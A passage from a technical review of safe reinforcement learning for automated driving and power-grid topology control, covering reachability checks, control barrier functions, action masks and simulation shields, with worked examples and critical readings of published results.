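The Choquet integral averages values using such weights. Suppose a state has a value of 10 under a small disturbance, 6 under a medium one and 2 under a large one, and each disturbance has a weight of 0.2 on its own. Then k must be about 2.81 for all three together to have a weight of 1. The small and medium disturbances together have a weight of 0.2 + 0.2 + 2.81 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.512.

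The calculation starts with the value that the state has under every disturbance, which is 2. It then adds each further gain, multiplied by the weight of the group of disturbances under which that gain is available:

2 × 1 + (6 − 2) × 0.512 + (10 − 6) × 0.2 = 4.85

The result falls between the worst case of 2 and the ordinary average of 6, so it is cautious but not as pessimistic as possible. For costs, the method uses a mirror-image measure that gives extra weight to high costs.

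The fuzzy Bellman operator uses this number in the usual learning target, in place of the value of the next state. With a reward of 1 and γ at 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 4.85, or about 5.4, instead of 6.4 with the ordinary average. Wan and colleagues proved that each repetition shrinks any error by a factor of γ, so the values converge. The policy then trains with a Lagrange multiplier as before.

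They also present a proof that their problem is equivalent to planning for the worst case, which would give the method a much stronger safety claim. The proof requires the fuzzy measure to admit the worst-case distribution, which puts all the probability on the most harmful disturbance. In the example above, the measure gives the small disturbance a weight of 0.2, so it admits only distributions that give that disturbance a probability of at least 20%. This excludes the worst case, which is why the result was 4.85 and not 2. Wan and colleagues argue that giving every disturbance a non-zero weight guarantees the condition, but non-zero weights on the less harmful disturbances exclude the worst-case distribution.

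The practical version departs further from the theory. A neural network sets the individual weights, and in the main text its last step is a softmax, which makes them add up to 1. The only k that fits such weights is 0, so the fuzzy measure becomes an ordinary probability and the Choquet integral becomes a weighted average. The proof refers to a sigmoid function instead, which lets the weights add up to more than 1. When they do, k is negative and the estimate tends to be optimistic. The printed formula for rewards also sorts the values in the wrong order, which would turn the 4.85 in the example into 7.15. The code may differ from the paper on these points, but as the method is published, its results may come from averaging over disturbed states rather than from fuzzy measures. The ablation study varies the number of disturbance levels but doesn't test a plain average.

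The results are mostly positive. Wan and colleagues added Fuz-RL to three safe RL algorithms and tested them on balancing a pole and flying a small drone, with disturbed sensors, controls or physical properties. The average return rose in 31 of 36 comparisons. The share of constraint violations fell in 29, stayed the same in five and rose in two. Against RAMU, an earlier method for uncertain conditions, Fuz-RL had higher returns in 83% of comparisons but fewer violations in only 53%.

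Violations sometimes remained common even after the method reduced them. When a drone followed a path with disturbed motors, one algorithm's violation rate fell from 0.81 to 0.64. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales poorly to states with many variables, which would be a problem for a large grid or a car surrounded by traffic.

The one power-grid test used a standard model with 10 generators and 46 lines. The controller had to keep the frequency between 59.8 and 60.2 hertz by adjusting generators and disconnecting consumers. Adding the fuzzy method to the same algorithm lowered the violation rate from 0.17 to 0.14 with noisy frequency measurements, from 0.16 to 0.13 with delayed and biased controls, and from 0.52 to 0.47 when the generators' properties differed from those expected. The test counted a line as overloaded only above 120% of its capacity. Jin advises treating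 grid frequency as a hard constraint, and a controller with violation rates of 0.13 to 0.47 falls far short of meeting one.

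## Planners and reachability checks around a learned driver

The merging shield replaced risky manoeuvres with braking but never checked that braking was safe. A reachability check also tests the fallback. It accepts a manoeuvre only if the car can complete it, or abandon it for a fallback, without colliding with anyone who behaves within stated limits. Much of the research on such checks for RL drivers comes from Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich.

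### Every position another driver could reach

A reachable set contains all the states a vehicle could be in at a given time. Set-based prediction computes the whole area that each neighbouring vehicle could occupy, whereas many planners predict one likely path for each.

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake or accelerate at up to 8 metres per second squared will be between 16 and 24 metres further along the road after one second. After two seconds the range is 24 to 56 metres. After three it is 25 to 96 metres, where the lower limit is the distance the vehicle needs to stop under full braking. The range of possible positions therefore widens from 8 metres after one second to 71 metres after three, and it also includes the neighbouring lane if the vehicle might change lanes.

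Traffic rules narrow these areas. Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, assume that other vehicles stay within limits on acceleration, do not reverse, and exceed the speed limit by at most 20%. They also assume that certain vehicles keep a safe distance from the automated car. A position counts as reachable only if it is consistent with all these assumptions. If the software detects a violation, it relaxes or drops the violated assumption until the violation ends.

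The software then computes the area the car would cover on its planned path and tests whether the two areas overlap at any time. It checks continuous time intervals because checking only isolated instants could miss a collision between them. If the areas do not overlap, no behaviour within the assumptions can cause a collision while the car follows the plan.

### Why the plan must end somewhere safe

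A collision-free plan can still end with the car unable to avoid a crash. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second is 62 metres behind a stationary lorry and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Ignoring reaction time, it needs 30²/(2 × 8), or about 56 metres, to stop, so it can still stop in time.

The policy now proposes holding this speed for 0.4 seconds. The car would move 12 metres and be 50 metres from the lorry, so a check that looks one step ahead approves. But the car can no longer stop. Even with full braking from that point, it hits the lorry at

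√(30² − 2 × 8 × 50) = 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h

Looking further ahead does not solve the problem. Over two seconds at constant speed, the car travels 60 metres and ends up 2 metres behind the lorry, so there is still no collision.

The check therefore also requires each plan to end in an invariant safe set, a set of states from which some control can keep the car safe forever. The Munich group calls this an "invariably safe set". Behind the stationary lorry, the set contains every state in which the gap is at least v²/16, which is 56 metres at a speed of 30, 25 metres at 20 and 6 metres at 10. Holding the speed for 0.4 seconds takes the car out of the set, so the check rejects that plan and accepts immediate braking.

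This requirement also keeps the guarantee valid from one decision to the next, because the car always has a verified plan that ends in a safe state. If the next check finds nothing acceptable, the car finishes the old plan and then carries out the fallback, such as braking to a halt.

Computing the full set takes too long, so researchers compute a smaller set guaranteed to lie inside it. Wang and Althoff include only states from which braking is enough and leave out those that require a swerve. They justify this by showing that the set of states saved by swerving was on average 13% smaller than the set saved by braking. However, this comparison doesn't show how many states swerving would save that braking would not.

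### Lane changes in recorded motorway traffic

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) used such a check to compute an action mask. The policy chose between changing lanes to the left, changing lanes to the right and carrying on. For each choice, a conventional planner generated possible trajectories up to 2.7 seconds long and added full braking at the end of each to test whether it ended in a safe state. The car never carried out this braking. If no choice passed, an adaptive cruise control with its own safety proof took over.

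The traffic came from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The researchers removed one vehicle from each scene of about 12 seconds and had the learned driver try to reach that vehicle's final position. They trained two kinds of neural network with PPO, each with and without the check, and the ranges in the table cover both kinds. As in the group's later studies, the collision figures leave out crashes that other vehicles caused.

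| Training | Test | Collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without check | Without check | 0.8–1.3% | 95–97% |
| Without check | With check | 0% | 87% |
| With check | With check | 0% | 75–87% |
| With check | Without check | 23–27% | 25–62% lower than in the first row |

The check eliminated the collisions that the learned driver caused, but reduced the share of goals reached by about 10 percentage points. One of the two networks lost another 12 points when trained with the check because it learned less well. Adding the check only after training therefore worked at least as well as training with it. Networks trained with the check performed very badly once it was removed, as did the masked policy in Craftax.

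Training in a simulator is also much faster without the check. A training step took 0.112 seconds without the check and 5.46 seconds with it, about 49 times as long. Policies trained with the check needed only a third as many steps, but training still took 16 times as long overall. Training on a real car would still need the check, because crashes there are unacceptable.

Krasowski and colleagues don't report how often the cruise control took over, but lane changes give some idea of how restrictive the check was. Early in training, policies changed lanes about five times per scene without the check and once with it. Both sets of policies ended up at about 0.2 lane changes per scene, twice the rate of the human drivers.

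### Junctions, where stopping may be dangerous

Braking is a poor fallback for a car in the middle of a junction. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff therefore gave the car two fallbacks in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (2022). It could brake to a standstill, or accelerate until it had left the junction and then brake.

Every 0.4 seconds, the policy chose from up to 63 combinations of lane, direction and acceleration. The software checked each combination for safe distances to vehicles in its lane and for conflicts with crossing traffic. To find conflicts, it located the zone where the car's path crossed a path open to another vehicle, then computed the earliest time that vehicle could arrive. It treated the zone as occupied from that time on, and the car's trajectory, including the fallback, had to stay out of it from then.

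The tests used recordings from three junctions in Aachen, with 959 to 1,966 scenarios per junction, and left out pedestrians and cyclists. Each cell below gives the share of test drives that reached the goal, followed by the share in which the learned driver caused a collision.

| Checks in use | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% / 4.1% | 44.4% / 7.2% | 75.0% / 1.4% |
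| Lane only | 75.8% / 1.9% | 54.6% / 4.6% | 71.2% / 2.4% |
| Junction only | 43.3% / 4.5% | 30.4% / 4.9% | 51.7% / 2.4% |
| Both | 29.9% / 0% | 25.3% / 0% | 28.8% / 0% |

The lane check alone helped the car reach its goal more often at two of the three junctions, apparently because the policy learned faster with fewer bad options. Only the two checks together prevented all collisions, but with both, the car failed to reach its goal in at least 70% of drives. Each drive had a time limit, so some of these failures may have been delays of a few seconds.

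Even these results rely on a fallback in which the car could accelerate out of the junction at 8 metres per second squared, enough to reach 100 km/h from a standstill in 3.5 seconds. Few family cars can do that. With more realistic acceleration, the check would have to reject more crossings.

### Correcting continuous steering and acceleration

Wang and Althoff later extended the method to continuous control. Their policy outputs steering and acceleration commands for the next two seconds. The software computes which parts of the road the car can reach without entering an area that others might occupy, and selects a connected corridor that ends in the invariant safe set. It then solves

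minimise Σ‖u − u_RL‖²

where u_RL is the policy's command at each time step and u is the command the car carries out. The solution must obey the car's dynamics, stay in the corridor and end in the safe set. This is action projection applied to a whole trajectory, first for speed and then for steering.

The researchers divided the highD recordings into 2,816 scenarios of 40 seconds each. They removed the 16.5% in which the software could not find a safe plan from the starting state, which was the recorded state of a human driver. During training on the remaining 2,352 scenarios, the protected policy never caused a collision or left the road, and it learned faster than an unprotected one. For the first third of its training, the unprotected policy crashed or left the road almost every time.

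Before training, they had also tested the check by feeding it random commands. The car caused no collisions, but that result excludes collisions in which another vehicle hit the car, which happened in 11.5% of scenarios. Recorded vehicles cannot react to a car that was not in the original scene, so this figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen on real roads.

Wang and Althoff describe the guarantees as real-time, but the check took 473 milliseconds on average and the car was meant to replan every 400 milliseconds. They expect faster code to help. If a check finishes late, the car can continue on its last verified plan, so the delay is not dangerous in itself, but that plan relies on an older prediction of the traffic.

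### Masks that accept a small risk

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2018) also deals with junctions, but its masks give a probabilistic guarantee. Each mask uses a forecast of how traffic is likely to move and removes only the actions whose collision risk is too high.

Suppose an approaching driver is indicating right, and a forecast gives a 2% chance that the driver will go straight on, into the automated car's path. A set-based check treats the driver's route straight ahead as occupied for as long as the driver could take it. A probabilistic mask with a 5% limit lets the car go. Over 50 such encounters, the chance of meeting at least one driver who goes straight on is about 64%, though many of those drivers would brake in time.

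Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, notes that probabilistic guarantees require less prior knowledge, because software can learn the model from data. The guarantee then depends on the model's accuracy, and driver behavior missing from the data can invalidate it. A second objection, from the 2020 lane-change study, is that earlier masks, including this one, give no guarantee when every action is unsafe. A verified fallback would solve that problem for a probabilistic mask too.

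### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a cheaper way to keep a car inside a safe set. The designer chooses a function h of the state that is positive or zero when the state is safe. The controller may then choose only actions that satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(current state)

where η is a number between 0 and 1. The safety margin h may shrink by at most a fraction η per step, so the car has to approach the boundary more and more slowly. For h to be a valid barrier function, every safe state must have at least one action that satisfies this condition.

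*Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* (Hegde and Bouroche, 2025) describes such a shield for connected automated vehicles, which exchange their positions and speeds by radio. The margin is the gap to the vehicle ahead minus the distance the car covers in half a second, minus a small buffer. Ignoring the buffer, a car travelling at 20 metres per second with a gap of 20 metres has a margin of 10 metres. Hegde and Bouroche set η to 0.0325 and run the controller 15 times a second, so this margin may shrink by at most 0.325 metres in the next step. A car that holds its speed can therefore close in on the vehicle ahead at no more than 4.9 metres per second. With a margin of 2 metres, the limit is about 1 metre per second.

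If the learned controller outputs a higher speed, the shield computes the smallest change in speed that satisfies the condition. A separate rule allows a lane change only if the margins to the vehicles ahead and behind in the new lane pass the same test. If the margins stop passing midway through the change, the car returns to its original lane.

Hegde and Bouroche simulated a motorway merge with up to eight vehicles and tested the best policies over 100 episodes. There were no crashes with the shield, compared with an average of 6.3 in light traffic and 5 in moderate traffic without it. The shield raised the average speed from 27.7 to 28.4 metres per second in light traffic and lowered it from 27.3 to 26.5 in moderate traffic. Every vehicle was automated, and the radio links had no delays or losses. They left out denser traffic because it might offer too few chances for a safe lane change.

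The half-second rule would not be enough on an ordinary road. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 20 metres behind a stationary vehicle, has a positive margin but needs 25 metres to stop when braking at 8 metres per second squared. No available action satisfies the condition in that state, so h is not a valid barrier function there. The optimisation still returns an answer because it permits violations at a high penalty. This situation was unlikely in the simulation, where vehicles started 50 metres apart and all used the same shield.

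Wang and Althoff compared their reachability check with an earlier barrier-function method by Wang, using random commands. The barrier method led to more unsafe outcomes as the planning horizon grew from 0.04 to 4 seconds, while the reachability check had none at any horizon. One reason is that the barrier method predicted hard braking by the vehicles ahead but not lane changes. The comparison favours the reachability check, though, because the barrier method was designed to plan a single step at a time.

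### Leaving the driving to a conventional planner

In *Integration of Reinforcement Learning Based Behavior Planning With Sampling Based Motion Planning*, Klimke, Völz and Buchholz (2023) used a learned policy to decide when a car should cross a junction and an existing conventional planner to work out its path.

The policy chooses one acceleration at a time and needs the result before choosing the next, but the planner needs a goal several seconds ahead. Klimke and colleagues therefore put a simulator inside the planning software. Starting from the current traffic, it gets an acceleration from the policy five times per simulated second until every vehicle has crossed the junction. The planner receives only the time and speed at which the car should enter the junction, and can choose its own smooth trajectory to meet them. The merging system described earlier also simulated manoeuvres, but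 with an MPC controller and only to check a choice already made.

The researchers tested the design in an Audi A6 on a test track. The crossing car existed only in software, so a mistake could not hurt anyone. They also switched off the planner's collision checks to expose any errors in the policy's decisions. In the first test, both cars approached at 10 metres per second, and the Audi slowed down and crossed second. In the second test, the other car drove at 8 metres per second, slower than the policy had been trained for. The Audi nearly collided with it when the software planned only once, at the start. When the software replanned every two seconds, the Audi crossed about a second later and was still 15 metres away when the other car passed.

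Simulations with three to six automated vehicles showed the same pattern. Six of the 40 scenarios ended in a collision with a single plan, and none did with replanning. The rehearsal alone is therefore not a safety check, because it follows only one expected course of events. The design's practical advantage is that the underlying planner can have its own collision checks, which engineers can verify without analysing a neural network. The researchers deliberately left these checks out of the track test, so its results do not show how safe the complete system would be.

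Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, went further and removed the learned policy. They kept only the network that estimates the value of each state (the critic) and let a conventional planner choose the actions. The planner generates candidate trajectories two seconds long, discards those that collide or are physically impossible, and picks the one with the lowest cost:

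cost of a trajectory = −Σ w × V(s), summed over its states

where V is the critic's estimate and w a weight. The reward measures how well the car obeys a traffic rule, so V estimates future compliance. This matters when a violation becomes unavoidable before it enters the planning horizon. A car overtaking a long lorry may be obeying every rule for the next two seconds and still be unable to return to the right-hand lane before a no-overtaking sign.

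Errors by the critic can lead the planner to choose a worse trajectory, but only from those that have passed the collision test, which is a sensible limit on a learned component. The evidence that the critic helps is weak. Its values began to fall about 70 metres before a sign, while a planner without learning reacted 50 metres before it. But the critic received the distance to a sign from up to 100 metres away, while the other planner detected signs from 50 metres away, and this difference alone could explain the earlier response. Huang and colleagues claim a significant increase in safety but report no collision or rule-violation rates.

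### Learning under a safety filter in 2026

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, trained a driver in CARLA that can speed up, slow down, hold its speed or change lane, but only when the action passes a safe-distance test. The test covers the vehicles ahead and behind in the car's own lane and the adjacent one. The system contains 11 deep Q-networks, each trained for a different subset of the four actions. If the first network's choice fails the test, the system switches to a network without that action.

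The table shows the percentage of test drives without a collision. With the simple filter, the software tries a single network's actions in order of Q-value until one passes. The last column gives results for a Lagrangian method with a cost limit. In the lower three rows, nearby vehicles sometimes forced their way into the car's lane.

| Setting | 11 networks | Simple filter | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
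| Two lanes | 100 | 100 | 96.9 |
| Merging | 100 | 100 | 57.1 |
| Exiting | 100 | 99.7 | 40.0 |
| Two lanes, forced lane changes | 92.9 | 38.0 | 37.9 |
| Merging, forced lane changes | 95.4 | 89.7 | 48.7 |
| Exiting, forced lane changes | 92.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 |

In normal traffic a simple filter was almost as safe as the full system, and both were safer than a limit on average cost. The extra networks helped the car take the right exit, which it did in 80% of drives, compared with 42% with the simple filter.

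The safe-distance test assumes that neighbouring vehicles stay in their lanes, so it is weaker when they are forced to change lanes. On a road with more than two lanes, the full system had no collisions in normal traffic but crashed in 13.4% of drives when other vehicles cut in. On two lanes, much of the full system's advantage over the simple filter seems to come from better rules for vehicles straddling a lane line. When Yan and colleagues gave the simple filter their rules for adapting the test to new situations, its collision-free rate on two lanes rose from 38.0% to 87.5%.

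The system also has no verified fallback. If the car is too close to the vehicles ahead and behind and cannot change lane, it can only hold its speed. Although the title refers to highways, the car's top speed in these tests was 10 metres per second (36 km/h). At the assumed braking rate, stopping takes about 8 metres from that speed and 75 metres from 30 metres per second.

The 13.4% is not directly comparable with the zeros from Munich because Yan and colleagues counted every collision, while the Munich studies excluded those that other drivers caused. A vehicle that forces its way into an occupied lane would usually be at fault.

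### Does planning for the worst make cars too cautious?

One argument against worst-case prediction is that the protected car reached its goal in fewer than a third of drives at the Aachen junctions. The researchers left out a fourth junction because the car mostly stopped there. Krasowski's 2024 thesis acknowledges that, without a tight definition of safety, standing still may be the only action a check can verify at an urban junction.

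The motorway results are better. In the 2020 study, average speeds with the check were almost identical to those of the human drivers. Performance suffered mainly in dense traffic, where the predicted areas left little free space. People merge in such traffic by relying on others to make room, and set-based prediction mostly does not account for that cooperation.

The Munich researchers' main reply is that the check can assume other drivers follow more of the traffic rules. Suppose a car 45 metres from a junction is approaching at 50 km/h. At constant speed it arrives in 3.2 seconds. If it might accelerate at 8 metres per second squared with no cap on its speed, the check has to allow for arrival in 2.0 seconds. If the check also assumes that the driver will not exceed 60 km/h, the earliest arrival is 2.7 seconds. That gives the automated car another 0.7 seconds to cross, and a right-of-way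 rule could let the check treat the junction as free. Krasowski and colleagues blame their low success rates mainly on conservative settings and expect more traffic rules, better fallbacks and a more complete check to help.

This reply is convincing about progress, but it changes the safety claim. Each added rule is another assumption that a real driver can break, for example by speeding, which is not rare, and the guarantee does not cover a resulting collision. The extra 0.7 seconds is reasonable only if the car can still limit the damage when the assumption fails, which none of these studies tested in detail.

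Human driving is also a poor benchmark for judging whether a safety check is too cautious. Wang and Althoff's software rejected the starting states of about one in six recorded drivers, though nearly all of them presumably finished their trips safely. Some of those rejections came from simplifications in the computation, but others may have occurred because drivers were following too closely to avoid a crash if the vehicle ahead had braked hard.

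In one respect the checks are not cautious enough. The 2020 study defines a safe following distance as

(v_f² − v_l²)/(2a) + v_f × t

where v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and leading vehicles, a is the maximum braking of both, and t is the reaction time. With its values of 11.5 metres per second squared and 0.32 seconds, two cars travelling at 30 metres per second need a gap of only 9.6 metres. German driving schools teach a gap of half the speedometer reading, which would be 54 metres. If the car in front can brake at 11.5 but the automated car manages only 8, perhaps because its tyres are worn, the gap it needs is about 27 metres. Wang and Althoff use nearly the same values in their check. A high braking figure is a cautious assumption about the vehicle ahead and an optimistic one about the car itself, so a check should use separate values for the two.

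## Masks and simulation checks for grid switching

Power flows on a grid are easier to predict than the behavior of other drivers, which a car's safety check has to allow for. Software can calculate the flow on every line from the grid's layout and the power entering and leaving at each point, so a controller can test a switching action before carrying it out. This test catches mistakes that an ordinary action mask misses, although some researchers call both "masks".

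### What a controller can switch

Topology control consists mainly of disconnecting lines and splitting substations. An operator splits a substation by opening the coupler that joins its busbars, often after moving some elements from one busbar to the other. Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026) point out in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* that moving elements changes the flows only if the operator also opens the coupler.

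The equipment for grid switching is already in place, and circuit breakers often survive tens of thousands of operations (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026, *Power Grid Topology Control*). The savings could be large. Westerbeck and colleagues put the cost of managing congestion in Germany at €2.9 billion in 2024.

Grid switching is difficult because there are so many options. A substation with n elements and two busbars has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ arrangements, which is 512 for ten elements and about 524,000 for twenty. On one European operator's grid, Westerbeck and colleagues counted 168,596 possible substation changes and 318 lines that an operator could disconnect. Choosing three of those changes and two of those lines gives about 4 × 10¹⁹ combinations. Software that checked 50,000 combinations a second would need about 25 million years to try them all.

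### How opening one line can overload another

Parallel lines share power in inverse proportion to their reactance, which is their opposition to alternating current. Suppose lines A, B and C connect the same two substations and together carry 1,000 megawatts. A has half the reactance of B or C, so it carries 500 megawatts while B and C carry 250 each. A's limit is 450 megawatts, and B and C each have a limit of 600. The table shows the line loadings for three possible actions.

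| Action | Line A | Line B | Line C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.11 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Open A | out of service | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Open B | 1.48 | out of service | 0.56 |

Opening the busiest line removes the overload, but opening a lightly loaded line makes it worse. If protective equipment then disconnects line A, line C must carry all 1,000 megawatts, which is 1.67 times its limit.

On a real grid with hundreds of lines, even experienced staff can misjudge such effects. On 4 November 2006, the German operator E.ON Netz opened a double line so that a cruise ship could pass along the river Ems. This added more than 600 megawatts to another line. Half an hour later, with that line close to its limit, staff joined two busbars in a substation without running a calculation first. They expected the line's current to fall by about 80 amperes. According to UCTE's *Interim Report System Disturbance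 on 4 November 2006* (2006), later simulations showed that it rose by 67 amperes instead. The line disconnected within two seconds. About 15 seconds later, the continental European grid had split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power.

### What each filter can catch

The grid masks described earlier block actions such as opening a line that is already open, and they require only the state of the equipment. A mask can also use the grid's layout. Westerbeck and colleagues exclude any switching action that would cut off part of the grid, immediately or after any outage on a standard list. Neither kind of mask requires calculating how much power each line would carry.

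In the three-line example, an equipment mask allows the controller to open A or B, because both lines are in service and both breakers work. The mask does not account for the effect on the other lines.

A simulation check does the missing calculation by making the proposed change in a model of the grid, finding the voltages at which power balances at every point, and working out the loading of each line. It rejects the action if any predicted loading exceeds 1, so it accepts opening A and rejects opening B. It would also reject doing nothing, because A is already overloaded. A shield that falls back on doing nothing whenever it rejects an action would leave that overload in place.

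### A mask with the line limits in the reward

*Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* describes a controller that researchers at the Technical University of Denmark trained with MaskablePPO on a test grid with nine buses (connection points) and three generators. The controller could take one action at a time: switch a line, change a generator's output by up to 50 megawatts, adjust a generator's voltage set-point, or wait.

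The mask covers equipment limits but not line loading. Its voltage range, 0.95 to 1.05 per unit, applies only to generator set-points, so the voltage where consumers connect could still fall outside it.

The reward has to discourage overloads, so it deducts 25 points for each overloaded line and 0.5 for each overload that would follow the loss of a single line, which is a breach of N-1 security. It also adds 20 times the damping ratio, which measures how quickly power swings die away after a disturbance. Raising that ratio from 0.08 to 0.15 adds 1.4 points per step, while two N-1 breaches deduct only 1 point, so a policy that maximises this reward would allow both breaches to get the better damping. A collision penalty in driving has the same weakness, because other rewards can outweigh it.

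The researchers trained five controllers with different random seeds, and five more without the damping reward. They tested all ten on 500 unseen load sequences of 20 steps. The highest average penalties per sequence were 0.05 for actual overloads and 0.021 for overloads after a line loss, which correspond to one actual overload and 21 potential ones over the 500 sequences.

These figures are good, but the lines may seldom have been under strain. A comparison policy acted only when it found an actual or potential overload, and it scored badly mainly because one generator had to exceed its limits to balance the grid. The controller's clearer benefit was improved damping. In the most favourable sequence, it reached a damping ratio of 15.4%, compared with 7.8% for the mostly idle policy. In the 20 sequences examined more closely, the grid could also withstand a short circuit for longer before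 its generators fell out of step.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, also rely on training to keep the grid within its limits. They turn voltage and line limits into costs in a CMDP, and a large language model rewrites poor switching decisions in the training data. A simulator checks each rewritten decision before the learner uses it. On two larger grids, their controller survived longer and had lower safety costs than the comparison methods. But the simulator checks only training data, so it does not stop the trained policy from overloading a line.

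### A shield that simulates the next step

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) puts the simulation check between the policy and the grid. Malik trained policies with PPO on a 14-substation grid in Grid2Op, the simulator used for the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions. According to the paper's appendix, a policy can only open one line or do nothing.

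Before each action, the shield simulates the next step and vetoes the action if a line would exceed its loading limit. The main text sets this limit at 1 and describes a search for the closest acceptable alternative, but the appendix sets it at 0.98 and replaces every vetoed action with doing nothing. In the hierarchical version, the policy proposes a goal for the grid's layout, and a lower layer checks the goal and carries it out.

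Each test lasted at most 200 steps. Malik ran 30 episodes under normal conditions and 20 with a forced line outage, then moved the policies to a larger grid without retraining them. Peak loading in the table is the highest loading in an episode, averaged over episodes.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Plain policy | 164.3 | 0.92 | none possible |
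| Normal | Plain policy with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | not given |
| Line outage | Plain policy | 50.4 | 1.21 | none possible |
| Line outage | Plain policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Line outage | Hierarchical with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid | Plain policy | 200.0 | 0.88 | none possible |
| Larger grid | Hierarchical, no shield | 200.0 | 0.98 | none possible |
| Larger grid | Hierarchical with shield | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

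Malik describes safety here as a hard rule that holds however good or bad the policy is. The outage test contradicts this, because the plain policy reached an average peak of 1.14 with the shield in place. The three-line example shows how that can happen. If a storm takes out B, the loading on A rises to 1.48. Opening A would then put C at 1.67, and opening C would put A at 2.22. Every available action, including doing nothing, fails the check, so the shield cannot remove the overload.

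The hierarchical controller did much better after an outage, but its shield intervened only once in every four episodes, so most of the improvement seems to come from the policy. Malik did not report an outage test of the hierarchical policy without its shield, which would have settled the question.

The transfer test on the larger grid was too easy to show that either the hierarchy or the shield is necessary. The plain policy survived every step without a shield and had almost the same peak loading as the full system, though the shield did lower the hierarchical policy's peak from 0.98 to 0.87. In another transfer test, on a grid Malik does not name, the controller survived 190 steps with a peak of 0.84.

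Malik also does not explain how a network built for a grid of 20 lines can take input from and control a larger one. The paper gives the larger grid 59 lines in one place and 118 buses in another, although connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines. It does not compare the controller with one that never acts, which matters because this controller can open lines but apparently cannot close them again. The text also contains an editing note about missing charts. Other researchers should repeat these tests before anyone relies on the figures.

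### Predicting overloads instead of simulating every action

Simulating tens of thousands of actions to find the best one is slow, even though each simulation is quick. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) instead train a neural network to predict the highest line loading one step after an action, given the action and the state of the grid. They train it on simulations of many actions in states where a line is close to its limit.

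In use, the controller does nothing until the highest loading passes a threshold. A mask then removes unavailable actions, and the network predicts the peak loading for each of the rest. The predictions give each action a weight proportional to

e^(−predicted peak loading / τ)

where τ is a temperature that sets how strongly the weights favour low loadings. Physicists call this form a Gibbs distribution, and "prior" means that it expresses a preference before the policy adds its own. The controller keeps the actions with the lowest predicted peaks, 64 or 512 of them depending on the grid. For each of these it adds β × (−predicted peak loading / τ) to the policy's score, where β sets the strength of the prior, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities.

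Suppose three actions have predicted peaks of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, and τ is 0.1. The prior gives the second action 37% of the first one's weight and the third 5%. With β at 1, it lowers the third action's score by 3 relative to the first. If the policy scores the third action 4 points higher than the first, the controller is 2.7 times as likely to choose the third, despite the predicted overload. Like a graded fuzzy mask, the prior influences the policy without ruling out any action.

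Dogoulis and Cordy tested the method on three grids, using five unseen weeks of operation for each. On the two smaller grids, they compared it with a greedy controller that simulates every action one step ahead. On the largest, they compared it with LJN, a specialised controller adapted from the winner of a 2023 competition.

| Grid | Available actions | Method | Average reward (thousands) | Time per step (milliseconds) |
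|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 209 | Plain PPO | 106.9 | 0.009 |
| 14 substations | 209 | Greedy simulation | 127.8 | 0.190 |
| 14 substations | 209 | Gibbs prior | 127.8 | 0.032 |
| 36 substations | 66,978 | Plain PPO | 120.5 | 4.1 |
| 36 substations | 66,978 | Greedy simulation | 158.5 | 184.2 |
| 36 substations | 66,978 | Gibbs prior | 150.0 | 0.9 |
| 118 buses | 73,357 | Plain PPO | 23.8 | 18.5 |
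| 118 buses | 73,357 | LJN | 137.4 | 81.5 |
| 118 buses | 73,357 | Gibbs prior | 84.6 | 32.4 |

On the 36-substation grid, the method earned about 95% of the greedy controller's reward and was roughly 200 times as fast. It also ran faster than plain PPO there, probably because its better decisions left the grid in danger less often.

The largest grid was much harder, with an opponent that could disconnect up to three lines at a time. The method kept the grid running for 435 steps on average, about 36 hours of a seven-day test. Plain PPO lasted 9 hours and LJN lasted 60. The method may have trailed LJN partly because it was limited to one switching action per step, while the rules allowed several.

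The speed gain matters less for a single decision than it appears to from the table, because a grid step lasts five minutes. The averages include steps at which the controller had nothing to decide, so an actual decision takes longer. But even if the greedy controller had to act at only one step in a hundred, its average of 184 milliseconds per step would amount to about 18 seconds per decision. The time saved would be more useful for checking further ahead or for testing each action against possible line failures.

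### Restoring power after an outage

Vu, Vu and colleagues (2023) had earlier applied masking to load restoration in *Safe Exploration Reinforcement Learning for Load Restoration using Invalid Action Masking*. They reported zero violations of physical limits, less training time and more stable exploration. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory posted the conference paper's abstract in 2024. Vu and colleagues give more detail in *Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Load Restoration* (2023).

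The method divides a local network into districts with their own solar panels, and a separate DQN controller operates the circuit breakers in each district. All the controllers propose a switch at the same time, and a power-flow simulator tests the combination. If the combination breaks a limit, the software picks one controller at random and sets its highest Q-value to minus infinity, so that it proposes its next-best action. This repeats until a combination passes. Vu and colleagues call this procedure a mask, but it is a repeated simulation check.

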